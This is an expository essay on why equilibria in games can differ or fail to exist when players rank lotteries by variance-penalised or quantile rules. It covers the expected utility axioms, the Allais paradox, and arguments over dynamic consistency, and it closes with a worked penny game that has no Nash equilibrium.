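# Expected utility and risk-sensitive decision rules in games: why their equilibria can disagree

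## Games, expected utility and Nash equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. Its best-known idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Since the 1940s, game theorists have nearly always assumed that doing better means getting a higher average payoff or utility, with every result weighted by its probability. Investors and insurers often judge risks in other ways. Some subtract a penalty for variability from the average, while others look at the amount they have a 95% chance of getting or exceeding. When players use such rules, a game can have different equilibria, more of them, or none, because Nash's theorem relies on properties of averages that these rules lack.

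### Games and lotteries

A finite game consists of some players, a finite list of actions for each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The penny game is a small example with payoffs in money, which Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, analysed with letters in place of the two prizes. Row chooses Top or Bottom. At the same time Column chooses Left or Right. Column then pays Row the following amount:

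| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 |

At every pair of actions in this game, one player would rather have chosen differently. Column would prefer Right at (Top, Left), and Row would prefer Bottom at (Top, Right). Column would prefer Left at (Bottom, Right), and Row would prefer Top at (Bottom, Left). Both players therefore have a reason to be unpredictable. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, which the player uses to draw an action at random. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action.

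Once Column mixes, Row faces lotteries, which are lists of possible payoffs with their probabilities. If Column plays Left half the time, Top gives Row a one-half chance of 2 and Bottom gives Row a one-half chance of 1. If Row mixes as well, Row's lottery is a mixture of those two in the proportions Row picks. Choosing a strategy therefore means choosing a lottery, so a player needs a rule for ranking lotteries. A best reply is a strategy that the player's own rule ranks highest, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to the others. This definition makes sense for any ranking rule. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, used expected payoff.

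This account assumes that players multiply the probabilities of successive lotteries, so that a half chance of a half chance counts as a quarter. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, dropped that assumption. Their players work backwards, replacing each second-stage lottery with the certain sum they value equally. With such players, an equilibrium always exists if both see themselves as moving first, but may not exist if both see themselves as moving second, even though the payoffs are the same.

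### The expected utility axioms

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard argument for ranking lotteries by an average. They proved that a person chooses as if to maximise an expected utility if and only if their preferences meet four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the conditions roughly as follows.

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries, if only to be indifferent between them.
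- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some chance mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the person prefers.

People would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note, which carries a small risk of death, even if they doubt continuity because they think they would accept no such risk for ten dollars. Independence has drawn more criticism than the other three axioms, mainly because many people's choices conflict with it. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* motivate it with a coin toss. On tails you receive a fixed lottery whatever you choose, and on heads you receive your choice of P or Q. If you would pick P after seeing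 heads, the argument goes, you should also pick P before the toss.

Completeness, transitivity and continuity already let us attach a number to every lottery so that better lotteries get higher numbers. Independence adds that the numbers are linear in the probabilities. The proof is short. Let B be the best prize and W the worst. For each lottery P there is exactly one number U(P), between 0 and 1, such that the person is indifferent between P and a ticket giving B with probability U(P) and W otherwise. Take U(P) as the value of P. Now mix P and Q with probabilities a and 1 − a. By independence, we may swap each of them for its ticket without changing how good the mixture is. Only B and W are left as prizes, and the total chance of B is aU(P) + (1 − a)U(Q). So

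U(aP + (1 − a)Q) = aU(P) + (1 − a)U(Q).

If we break a lottery down in this way into single prizes, its value is the sum of each prize's utility times that prize's probability. In the encyclopedia's example, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Utilities of 1, 3/4 and 0 describe this person, and so do 5, 4 and 1, because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. The preferences do fix the ratio of the gaps in utility between prizes.

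Expected value is the special case of expected utility in which the utility of a sum of money equals the sum. A player who maximises expected value is risk-neutral.

### The penny game between risk-neutral players

For an expected utility maximiser, the value of a mixed strategy is the average of the values of its actions, weighted by their probabilities. If one action is worth less than another, shifting probability from it to the better one raises the average. A player therefore mixes two actions only when they are equally good. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) uses this to show that a set of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every action that any player uses with positive probability is optimal against the others' strategies.

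We can use the test to solve the penny game. Let Column play Left with probability q. Row wins 2q on average by playing Top and 1 − q by playing Bottom, which are equal only at q = 1/3. Let Row play Top with probability p. Column loses 2p on average by playing Left and 1 − p by playing Right, which are equal only at p = 1/3. In equilibrium, Row plays Top with probability 1/3 and Column plays Left with probability 1/3. Row wins 2 with probability 1/9 and 1 with probability 4/9, for an average of 2/3.

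Row goes for the larger prize only a third of the time because no other proportion leaves Column willing to mix too. Row has no private reason to prefer one-third to one-half, since any mixture, or no mixing at all, would average 2/3 against a Column who plays Left a third of the time. The construction depends on a player who is indifferent between two actions being equally content to let chance pick between them, and independence guarantees this.

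### Why an equilibrium exists

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. In his 1950 proof, which takes a few lines, he maps each combination of strategies, one for each player, to the set of all best replies to it. If this map meets two main conditions, a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that some combination belongs to its own set of best replies and is therefore an equilibrium.

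In the penny game, Row's best reply is Bottom when q is below 1/3 and Top when q is above it. At q = 1/3 every mixture is a best reply, and on a graph of Row's best replies these mixtures form a line connecting Bottom and Top. Column's graph has the same shape turned on its side, and the two graphs cross in the interior of their connecting lines, at p = q = 1/3. The graphs would not cross if the interiors of those lines were removed.

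The proof first requires that best replies vary continuously enough. If Column's strategies approach some limit, and Row's best replies to them also approach a limit, then Row's limit must be a best reply to Column's. (The technical terms are a closed graph and upper hemicontinuity.) This holds when a small change in the probabilities changes the value of a strategy only a little. *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny, 2020) retells an example by Maurice Sion in which this condition fails. Two players each name a number from 0 to 1. The first wins 1 from the second by naming 0 when the second's number is at most 1/2, or by naming 1 when it is above 1/2. The first player can win against any number the second names, and the second can avoid losing against any number the first names, so no pair of numbers is an equilibrium. The sets of best replies in Sion's game are convex, so the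 failure is due entirely to the jump in payoffs at 1/2.

Nash's proof also requires convexity, meaning that if two strategies are both best replies, every mixture of them is too. Linearity guarantees this, because the average of two equal values is that same value, but the weaker condition of quasiconcavity is enough. A decision rule is quasiconcave if it never ranks a mixture below the worse of its two parts. If both parts have the highest value a player can reach, a quasiconcave rule must give the mixture that value too, so the mixture is also a best reply. Nash's conclusion therefore holds even for players who violate independence, as long as their rules are continuous and quasiconcave. Crawford points out that von Neumann's original theorem on two-person zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, assumed only quasiconcavity.

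Nash's second proof, in the 1951 paper, uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. By that theorem, any continuous map of the strategy space into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. This proof relies on averages more visibly than the first. Nash compares each action's average payoff with that of the player's current mixture, adds any gain to the action's weight, and rescales the weights to sum to one. Suppose both players of the penny game start at one-half. Top is worth 1 to Row, Bottom 1/2 and the mixture 3/4, so Top gains a weight of 1/4 and its probability becomes (1/2 + 1/4)/(1 + 1/4) = 0.6. In the same step, Column's probability of Left falls to 0.4.

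Under expected utility, a mixture's value is the average of its actions' values, so at least one action in use does no better than the mixture. The map adds no weight to that action, so its probability would fall if any other action gained weight. At a fixed point of the map its probability stays the same, so no action gains weight. Hence no player can improve, and the point is an equilibrium. For a player who dislikes mixing as such, a mixture may be worth less than every action in it, and the argument then fails.

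### Two meanings of risk aversion

People who call a player "risk-averse" may mean either of two things, and only one of them threatens Nash's theorem.

The older meaning goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century, who distinguished money from its utility and supposed that each further coin adds less utility than the one before, which makes the utility function concave. For example, if someone's utility is the square root of the money, a coin toss between 0 and 4 has an average payoff of 2 but an expected utility of 1, the same as a sure payoff of 1. This person is quite averse to risk and still satisfies all four axioms. In a game, concave utility only replaces the money in the payoff table with utilities, and Nash's theorem applies to the new table as it did to the old.

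The relabelling can still move the equilibrium. If Row has the square-root utility in the penny game and Column stays risk-neutral, Row's prizes become about 1.41 and 1. Row is then indifferent when Column plays Left with probability 0.41, up from 0.33, so Row's risk aversion changes Column's equilibrium strategy. Row's own strategy stays at one-third because it depends on Column's payoffs, which have not changed.

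The newer meaning covers rules that no relabelling of payoffs can reproduce. *Narrow Bracketing and Risk in Games* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction between earlier work that transforms payoffs by a utility function and the attitudes it derives, which include responding to a weighted blend of a lottery's lowest, highest and average payoffs. The newer rules that matter most for what follows are the variance penalty and the quantile rule.

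**The variance penalty** values a lottery at its mean minus λ times its variance, where λ is a positive number measuring risk aversion and the variance is the average squared distance of the payoff from its mean. The rule comes from the portfolio theory that Harry Markowitz and others developed from about 1950. Actuaries use a similar rule to set premiums, adding a multiple of the variance to the expected cost. Mavronicolas and Monien (2015), in *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations*, use the actuarial form because their players minimise costs. The valuation, which is convex for a player who maximises payoffs, is therefore concave for their players.

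With λ = 1/4, the earlier coin toss between 0 and 4 has mean 2 and variance 4, so the variance-penalising player values it the same as a sure 1. So does the square-root player. Now suppose a second coin decides whether the player gets the sure 1 or the toss. This gives a lottery that yields 1 with probability 1/2, and 0 or 4 with probability 1/4 each. The square-root player still values it the same as a sure 1. But its mean is 1.5 and its variance 2.25, so the variance-penalising player values it at only 0.9375. That player is indifferent between the sure 1 and the toss, yet values a coin flip between them 0.0625 less than either one. This violates the independence axiom, so no expected utility function can represent the player's preferences.

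Mixing two lotteries with means m and n, in probabilities a and 1 − a, gives a value that is λa(1 − a)(m − n)² below the weighted average of their values. The loss arises because uncertainty about which lottery one will get adds variance whenever the means differ. A quadratic utility function, x − λx², cannot replace the variance penalty, because its expectation subtracts only a multiple of the average square, which is linear in the probabilities. The variance is the average square minus the square of the mean, and the square of the mean is not linear in the probabilities.

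A rule is quasiconvex if it never ranks a mixture above the better of its two parts, and quasiconcave if it never ranks a mixture below the worse one. The variance penalty is quasiconvex but not quasiconcave, since the mixture in the example ranked below both parts. A rule that adds a quarter of the variance to the mean is quasiconcave but not quasiconvex. A player who uses it values a sure 3 and an even toss between 0 and 4 equally, at 3, but values an even mixture of them at 3.0625, and so would rather flip a coin between the two than choose either. An expected utility is always both quasiconvex and quasiconcave.

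Crawford compares a preference for mixtures to a shopper's taste for variety and shows that it is compatible with strict risk aversion. Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010), in *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, warn against a further confusion over the word "concave". Bernoulli's utility is concave in money, but the property that matters for best replies is quasiconcavity in the probabilities. A variance penalty expresses risk aversion but is convex in the probabilities, which is why it can leave a game without any equilibrium.

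Doubling every payoff in a game does not change a risk-neutral player's choices, but it doubles the mean and quadruples the variance. A value of λ therefore means little without the payoff units, such as pennies or pounds.

**The quantile rule** values a lottery at its τ-quantile, the smallest payoff x such that the probability of getting x or less is at least τ. With τ = 1/2, this is the median. A cautious player might set τ at 0.05. Fiat and Papadimitriou describe essentially this kind of player, an agent who cares about her "almost certain bottom line", the amount she gets with probability at least 0.95.

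A median-maximiser also violates independence, and more sharply. Given a choice between a sure 2 and a 60 per cent chance of 3, otherwise nothing, this player takes the gamble because its median is 3. Now suppose each option is mixed with a one-in-five chance of getting nothing. The gamble pays 3 with probability 0.48, so its median drops to 0, while the other option pays 2 with probability 0.8 and keeps its median of 2. The player's preference reverses, although both options were changed in the same way.

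The quantile rule nevertheless affects a different part of Nash's proof than the variance penalty does. The median of a mixture of two lotteries always lies between their medians or equals one of them, and the same is true of any other quantile. The rule is therefore both quasiconcave and quasiconvex, though not linear, and sets of best replies stay convex. But the rule is not continuous. A lottery that pays 2 with probability exactly one-half, and otherwise nothing, has a median of 0 under the definition above, but any increase in that probability raises the median to 2.

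## The Allais choices and the case for expected utility

The usual argument for mixed strategies assumes the independence axiom, so whether a rational person must obey that axiom matters for games as well as for single decisions. The best-known argument against the axiom comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who devised a pair of choices in 1952. Later experimenters replaced his prizes of hundreds of millions of francs with millions of dollars.

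| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| **First choice** | 1 million for certain | 5 million with probability 0.10, 1 million with probability 0.89, nothing with probability 0.01 |
| **Second choice** | 1 million with probability 0.11, otherwise nothing | 5 million with probability 0.10, otherwise nothing |

Many people take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. In the first, a 1% risk of getting nothing seems too much when a million is certain. In the second, the chances of winning, 10% and 11%, look nearly alike, and 5 million is far more than 1 million.

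No utility function fits both choices. Write u(x) for the utility of x million. Taking the safer option first means that

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0),

and if we subtract 0.89u(1) from both sides, we get 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0). Taking the riskier option second means that

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

and if we subtract 0.89u(0), we get 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1). The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are, so Bernoulli's concave utility is no help. The opposite pattern, riskier first and safer second, leads to the same contradiction with the signs reversed.

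The algebra counts against expected utility as a whole. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, traces the conflict to the independence axiom. Let G be a gamble that pays 5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. In both Allais choices, the chooser picks either a certain million or G, and has an 11% chance of receiving that pick. In the other 89% of cases, the chooser gets a million in the first choice and nothing in the second, regardless of the pick. By independence, this difference between the two choices should not affect which option the chooser prefers.

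This step treats an 11% chance of G as a 10% chance of 5 million. People who do not multiply probabilities in this way could make the common choices without violating independence, so we cannot tell from the choices alone which assumption has failed. According to Mongin, most theorists blame independence, partly for the practical reason that rival theories are easier to develop on the assumption that people do multiply.

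### How often people choose this way

Allais sent out a questionnaire in 1952 and reported in 1979 that 46% of the answers to his pair of choices violated expected utility. In the first proper experiments, published between 1968 and 1979, the rate ranged from 27% to 61%. The highest rate came from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who carefully chose a certain prize of 2,400 and a top prize of only 2,500, so people had little to gain by giving up certainty.

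Later results vary much more. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the pattern fragile. The pattern is common when the prizes are huge and hypothetical. In one research project, 34% of a Dutch sample asked about hypothetical prizes in the millions showed the Allais pattern, and 16% showed the opposite one. Among students in the same project who played for real prizes of up to about $28, the figures were 7% and 1%.

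Presentation also affects how often people make the Allais choices. When John Conlisk described the options as plain lists of probabilities, 44% of his subjects made those choices. When he used three steps to describe lotteries with the same imaginary millions, only 11% did.

The opposite pattern also violates expected utility, so these results do not vindicate the theory. Blavatskyy and colleagues found that pattern mainly where the riskier option moved equal or nearly equal probability to the best and worst prizes, rather than ten times as much to the best as to the worst. In one such experiment, with real money, 56% of subjects chose the riskier option first and the safer one second, and 3% made the choices Allais expected.

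Mongin shows from the records of a 1952 conference in Paris that Allais was arguing about "the rational man", not "the real man", so he would not have rested his case on such counts. He thought prudent people who understood probability could make these choices on reflection. His American opponents, among them Paul Samuelson and Leonard Savage, thought reflection would lead such people to change one of the two choices.

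### The sure-thing argument

Savage made the common choices himself when he first saw the problem. He later concluded that they were a mistake and explained why by imagining a draw from a hundred numbered tickets, with prizes in millions.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First choice, safer** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **First choice, riskier** | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| **Second choice, safer** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
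| **Second choice, riskier** | 0 | 5 | 0 |

In each choice, both options pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so those tickets give no reason to prefer either option. On tickets 1 to 11, the two choices are identical. By this sure-thing argument, anyone who takes the safer option in one choice should also take it in the other. Savage's own principle concerns events without given probabilities, and Mongin notes that it is not equivalent to independence, although people at the time often conflated the two.

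The argument assumes that the prizes on undrawn tickets don't affect how good the drawn ticket's prize is. A critic can deny this. Someone who takes the riskier option in the first choice and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million. In the second choice, the same person would probably have won nothing anyway, and may feel less regret.

A defender of expected utility can answer that the regret belongs in the table. If "nothing, after refusing a certain million" is a worse result than plain "nothing", the two choices no longer have the same results on tickets 1 to 11, and the common pattern satisfies independence. But if we may redescribe a result whenever someone's choices require it, no choices could violate the axiom, and it would give no advice. The defender needs some limit on which feelings count, and the axioms do not supply one.

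Experiments bear on the argument only indirectly. Weber (2007), in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, found that the pattern disappeared when the description split the outcomes into separate events, as Savage's table does. Savage would say that the clearer description removes a mistake. Allais could say that reading the table column by column hides that one option is certain, which was the chooser's reason for taking it.

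### Trading a violator into a loss

Defenders of independence also argue that people who violate it will fail to carry out their own plans, and that a trader could profit from this.

Suppose the second Allais choice happens in two stages. In 89 cases out of 100, a first draw leaves the person with nothing. In the other 11, the person chooses between a certain million and the gamble G. Before the draw, someone with the common preferences plans to take G, since a 10% chance of 5 million seems better than an 11% chance of 1 million. If they prefer the certain million once the choice arrives, they will abandon that plan. If they prefer G, they will instead abandon their plan to take the million in the first Allais choice, staged the same way. So they will abandon one of the two plans unless they are exactly indifferent between the million and G. Bidders in a falling-price auction may abandon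 their plans for the same reason.

Green (1987), in *"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, worked out when a trader can profit from such failures. People make book against themselves when they accept a series of trades, each acceptable at the time, that together leave them worse off. For example, the variance-penalising player with λ = 1/4 values a toss between 0 and 4 the same as a sure 1. Suppose this player holds a coin flip that gives the sure 1 on heads and the toss on tails, which is worth only 0.9375 to the player.

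1. Before the first coin lands, the trader offers to replace the toss with a sure 1, for a fee of 0.06 whatever happens. The player would then have 0.94 for certain, and accepts.
2. The coin lands tails. The trader offers to take back the sure 1 in return for the toss and a bonus of 0.01. The player values the toss the same as the sure 1, and accepts.
3. The player now holds the original toss again but is 0.05 poorer. If the coin had landed heads, the player would have been 0.06 poorer.

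Green proved that a trader who can observe how the player's lottery turns out can do something like this, from at least one starting lottery, to anyone who violates independence. He assumed that preferences are continuous and respect stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if its chance of exceeding each payoff level is at least as high, and is higher for some level.

The result is weaker for players who start with a certain sum. To be safe from trades that lead to a dominated lottery, they need only a quasiconvex rule, which never prefers a mixture to both of its parts. The player who adds a quarter of the variance to the mean is not safe. Starting with a sure 3.0625, this player will exchange it for an even mixture of a sure 3 and the toss between 0 and 4, which the player values equally. Once a first coin settles the mixture, the player has either a sure 3 or the toss, which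 the player also values at 3 and will exchange for a sure 3. Either way, the player ends with 3 and has lost 0.0625 for certain.

A quasiconvex rule prevents this because a player who accepts a mixture in place of a sum must value some part of the mixture at least as highly as the sum. The same holds for every later exchange, so the player must value at least one of the final lotteries as highly as the original sum. If the rule also respects dominance, the trader cannot have taken money from the player in every case.

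This is awkward for game theory because Nash's proof needs quasiconcavity, while Green's argument favours quasiconvexity. A strictly quasiconvex player who starts with a guaranteed sum is safe from Green's trader, but refuses to randomise, so a game may have no equilibrium. Observed choices do not settle which property to assume. Crawford cites an experiment by Clyde Coombs and Lily Huang in which 45% of people's rankings conflicted with linearity. Of those, 59% fitted strict quasiconcavity and 41% strict quasiconvexity.

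Peter Hammond reached a stronger conclusion than Green by requiring that people carry out the plans they make and that, at each point, they consider only what can still happen. Only expected utility meets both requirements in every decision problem. Dekel and colleagues compare this with other results on consistency over time, which range from no restriction on preferences, through Green's quasiconvexity, to expected utility. The results differ because the theorists make different assumptions about how people treat a risk that is already past.

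### Replies about past risks and plans

The trader's scheme in the example works only on a player who does not look ahead. Decision theorists call a player who does look ahead a sophisticated chooser. Such a player foresees taking the toss back and refuses the first offer, because its only lasting effect would be the fee. Refusing avoids this loss, but the player also misses the sure 0.94, which a binding promise would have secured. Sophisticated choosers who violate expected utility will therefore often pay to bind themselves in advance.

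In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), Machina rejected Hammond's requirement that people should consider only what can still happen. Machina argued that a person has borne a risk even if the risked outcome didn't occur, so the risk may still affect what the person wants. After tails, the player in the example still takes into account that the coin could have landed heads, and so compares the whole original lottery, less the fees, with 0.94 in every case. The player then refuses to take the toss back. Such preferences always agree with the earlier plan, so the trader makes nothing.

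This reply creates problems, especially in games. Game theorists often solve a game backwards from its last moves and treat each later stage as a separate game. Dekel and colleagues show by example that Machina's approach conflicts with this method, because a player's best move at a late stage can depend on prizes in parts of the game that play never reached.

*Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences* (Border and Segal, 1994) raises a different difficulty by showing that preferences that are differentiable and consistent in Machina's sense come arbitrarily close to expected utility after a sufficiently unlikely event. Most people could describe their present circumstances as the result of many unlikely events. If all of those events count as risks already borne, Machina's reply may leave people little room to depart from expected utility now.

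Edward McClennen's answer was resolute choice, which means picking the best plan at the outset and carrying it out even if another option looks better later. The player in the example would keep the sure 0.94 because that was the plan. Unlike Machina's player, who no longer wants the toss, McClennen's player may want it and still decline. Critics therefore object that resolute people sometimes act against their own preferences, and ask what reason they have to do so.

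The answer may depend on a person's goals, a possibility Johanna Thoma takes up in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018). If someone cares about the riskiness of a prospect for its own sake, losing money does not show that they chose badly. Thoma argues elsewhere that if the person cares only about results, preferences between gambles are just a means to those results, and overriding them for the sake of a plan can be rational. I find this second argument less convincing for a single choice than for a long plan, because a person at the last step has only that step left to take.

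### Caring about the whole gamble

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the Allais choices without appealing to regret or past risks. On her view, people with the same beliefs and utilities can rationally differ in how they pursue their goals. A prudent person gives more weight to the worst that could happen, and a venturesome person gives more weight to the best.

Buchak's rule starts with the utility of the worst outcome. It then adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, the rule is expected utility. Her usual example of a prudent person has r(p) = p², so an improvement with probability 1/2 gets a weight of only 1/4.

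This function gives the Allais pattern if, for example, utility is the square root of the money in millions. The certain million is worth 1. The riskier option in the first choice gives at least 1 million with probability 0.99 and 5 million with probability 0.10. Since 5 million has 1.236 more utility than 1 million, this option is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1.236, or about 0.992. In the second choice, the safer option is worth 0.11² × 1, or about 0.012, and the riskier one is worth 0.10² × 2.236, or about 0.022. The person therefore chooses the certain million in the first choice and the riskier option in the second.

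One objection is that only one outcome will happen, so the spread of the others should not matter. Buchak can reply that people choose between gambles before they know the outcome, and that a guaranteed minimum is a property of the gamble itself. The two sides then disagree about the premise of the sure-thing argument, so neither can use that premise against the other without begging the question.

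Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, gives an answer that does not depend on it. She begins with a bet that Samuelson offered a colleague, an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Buchak's rule fits both answers. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, one bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, while a hundred together are worth the same as receiving $4,004.56 for sure.

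However, people face many small risks of this kind, such as taking an unreliable train or trying a new place for lunch. A resolute person who considers them all together should accept nearly every one, because under Buchak's rule the value per bet approaches the bet's expected utility as the number of bets grows. Prudent people would then act almost exactly like expected utility maximisers. They could avoid this by considering each bet alone, but Thoma argues that their choices under the rule would then depend on how they happened to divide up their decisions.

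Her answer is strongest against caution over small, frequent risks. It is weaker against the original Allais choices, since few people will face enough gambles over millions for the results to even out. R. A. Briggs separately objects that sophisticated people who follow Buchak's rule can end up with less than they would have been certain to get from another available series of choices. Buchak denies that this makes them irrational.

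### The long-run argument

People sometimes defend expected value on the simpler ground that it pays best in the long run. The law of large numbers gives this some support. If someone repeats the same bet many times with independent results, the average result will very probably be close to the expected value. A hundred of Samuelson's bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and about a 0.04% chance of losing money overall.

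However, the law applies to the average, not the total. The spread of the total, measured by its standard deviation, rises from $150 for one bet to $1,500 for a hundred, and the largest possible loss rises from $100 to $10,000. The law also does not support expected utility in general, because it applies to quantities that add up from one bet to the next, as money does. A person's utility for their final wealth need not add up this way.

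Samuelson objected that his colleague could not be an expected utility maximiser if he accepted the series but would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during it. After 99 bets, he would rather not play the last one, whatever he has won or lost, so 99 bets are better than 100. By the same reasoning, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none, so an expected utility maximiser with these preferences would refuse the whole series.

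The assumption about wealth is the weak point. Thoma shows that an expected utility maximiser who refused the bet at every relevant wealth level would value an extra dollar at most 0.2% as much after gaining $2,000 as after losing $100. Hardly anyone's marginal utility can fall that fast. It is more natural to conclude that an expected utility maximiser should accept the single bet too, unless $100 is a large part of their wealth.

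Repeating a bet also doesn't change whether a variance-penalising player accepts it. The mean and variance of the total over n independent plays are both n times those of one play, so the total is worth n times as much to the player, and a player who refuses one play must refuse all n. However, *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* (DeKay, Schley and colleagues, 2016) found, in seven studies with 2,391 participants, that violations closely related to Allais's became smaller when people were to play a gamble many times, but did not disappear.

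A single game is not a long run. In the risk-neutral equilibrium of the penny game, Row wins 2/3 on average, but one round pays 0, 1 or 2. Over 900 independent rounds, Row's total would probably fall between 560 and 640. But if Row plays all 900 against the same Column, each can respond to what the other has done, so the rounds may not be independent. The players are then in a different game, whose strategies are plans for the whole series. If Row instead played 900 different opponents once each, Row would have a reason to care about averages, but each opponent would still be playing only once.

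### Choosing against an opponent

Most of these arguments concern games against nature, in which chance decides the result rather than an opponent with a stake in it. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, points out that in a game between two players, Row must treat Column's actions like uncertain states of the world and also recognise that Column is reasoning about Row in the same way. Sugden questions whether these two requirements are compatible.

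The trading argument is also less far-fetched when the player has an opponent. Green's trader has to know the player's preferences and want the player's money. In the penny game Column wants Row's money, and game theorists commonly assume that players know each other's preferences. But Column can only choose Left or Right, so Column cannot offer Row a series of trades. Row may therefore lose nothing in a particular game by violating independence, even if a trader could exploit the violation.

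Crawford asks what rationality means in games if players violate independence. He hopes for one standard that covers both games and individual decisions. Since people can have complete, transitive and continuous preferences without independence, he would like game theory not to require it either. This is difficult because a mixed strategy is itself a two-stage plan in which Row first draws an action at random and then has to play it.

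Under expected utility, Row is indifferent between the actions in the mixture, so Row has no reason to depart from the draw. A player who strictly prefers mixing may want to draw again after seeing the result, because the player still prefers mixing. Crawford assumes that players can commit to the first draw. Machina's account of past risks or McClennen's resolute choice could also justify keeping to it.

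Commitment does not help with a player who dislikes mixing. Crawford notes that a strictly quasiconvex player would pay a fee to avoid randomising between two lotteries they value equally. If Row is such a player, Row will choose either Top or Bottom. If Column can work out which, Column will choose the column that pays Row nothing, and Row will want to switch.

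## A penny game in which a variance penalty removes the Nash equilibrium

The penny game no longer has a Nash equilibrium if Row and Column play for the same prizes as before but each values a lottery at its mean minus λ times its variance, with λ = 1/4. This happens even though the penalty is too small to make either player prefer a dominated lottery when payments are at most 2. If λ were above 1/2, Row would prefer getting nothing to a very small chance of 2.

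### What it costs to mix

The loss from mixing mentioned earlier follows from the definition of variance. Suppose a player mixes two actions with means m and n, in probabilities p and 1 − p. The average square of the mixture is just the weighted average of the two average squares, so any extra variance must come from the squared mean. Multiplying out the brackets gives

pm² + (1 − p)n² − (pm + (1 − p)n)² = p(1 − p)(m − n)².

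The variance of the mixture exceeds the weighted average of the two variances by this amount, so the mixture's value is lower than the weighted average of the two values by λ times this amount. The reduction is zero if the two means are equal, and otherwise it is largest for an even mixture. A mixture can therefore be worth as much as the better of its two actions only if the actions have the same value and the same mean, and so the same variance.

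### Why neither player will mix

In the risk-neutral equilibrium, Column plays Left a third of the time, and Top and Bottom both pay Row 2/3 on average. But Top has four times the variance, because it gives a smaller chance of a larger prize. With the penalty, Row values Top at 0.444 and Bottom at 0.611, so it plays Bottom. Row would be willing to play Top only if Column played Left more often.

If Column plays Left with probability q, Top is worth 2q − q(1 − q) to Row and Bottom is worth (1 − q) − q(1 − q)/4. These are equal when 3q² + 9q − 4 = 0, which gives q = 0.393. Both actions are then worth 0.547, though their means differ, at 0.786 for Top and 0.607 for Bottom. If Row tosses a fair coin to choose between them, Row gets 2 with probability 0.196, 1 with probability 0.304 and otherwise nothing. This lottery has a mean of 0.696 and a variance of 0.604, so it is worth 0.545, which is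 0.002 less than either action alone.

Row therefore never mixes. Row plays Bottom if q is below 0.393 and Top if q is above it. At exactly 0.393, Row is indifferent between the two actions but prefers either one to any mixture of them. The graph of Row's best replies therefore keeps the two endpoints at q = 0.393 but loses the line that connected them.

If Row plays Top with probability p, Left is worth −2p − p(1 − p) to Column and Right is worth −(1 − p) − p(1 − p)/4. The two actions are equal at p = 0.283, where each is worth −0.768. Column will not mix there either.

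A Nash equilibrium would thus have to be a pair of pure strategies, but at each of the four pairs one player wants to switch. The penalty does not change this, because the payments at each pair are certain and so have no variance. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium.

If Row played Top with probability 0.283 and Column played Left with probability 0.393, Row could gain only 0.0016 by switching to a single action instead of mixing, and Column only 0.0014. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies an approximate equilibrium, and it may be good enough for many purposes. But a player gains by switching only if the other player can't tell which action they will choose, and Row wins nothing if Column can tell.

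### Crawford's general result

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern noticed in 1944 that their solution for two-person games seemed to depend on the linearity of expected values. They suggested investigating which other concepts could replace expectation without interfering with the solution. Crawford, who quotes the passage, found little work on the question in the following four decades.

His own example is the penny game with any two positive prizes, a at (Top, Left) and b at (Bottom, Right). He assumes that both players respect stochastic dominance and that at least one has strictly quasiconvex preferences, so that a mixture of two different lotteries is worse than the better of them. If a and b differ, the game has no Nash equilibrium. By dominance, the only best reply to a pure strategy is another pure strategy, and no pure pair is an equilibrium. Both players would have to mix, but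 the strictly quasiconvex player will not. This holds even if only Row penalises variance and Column is risk-neutral and willing to mix.

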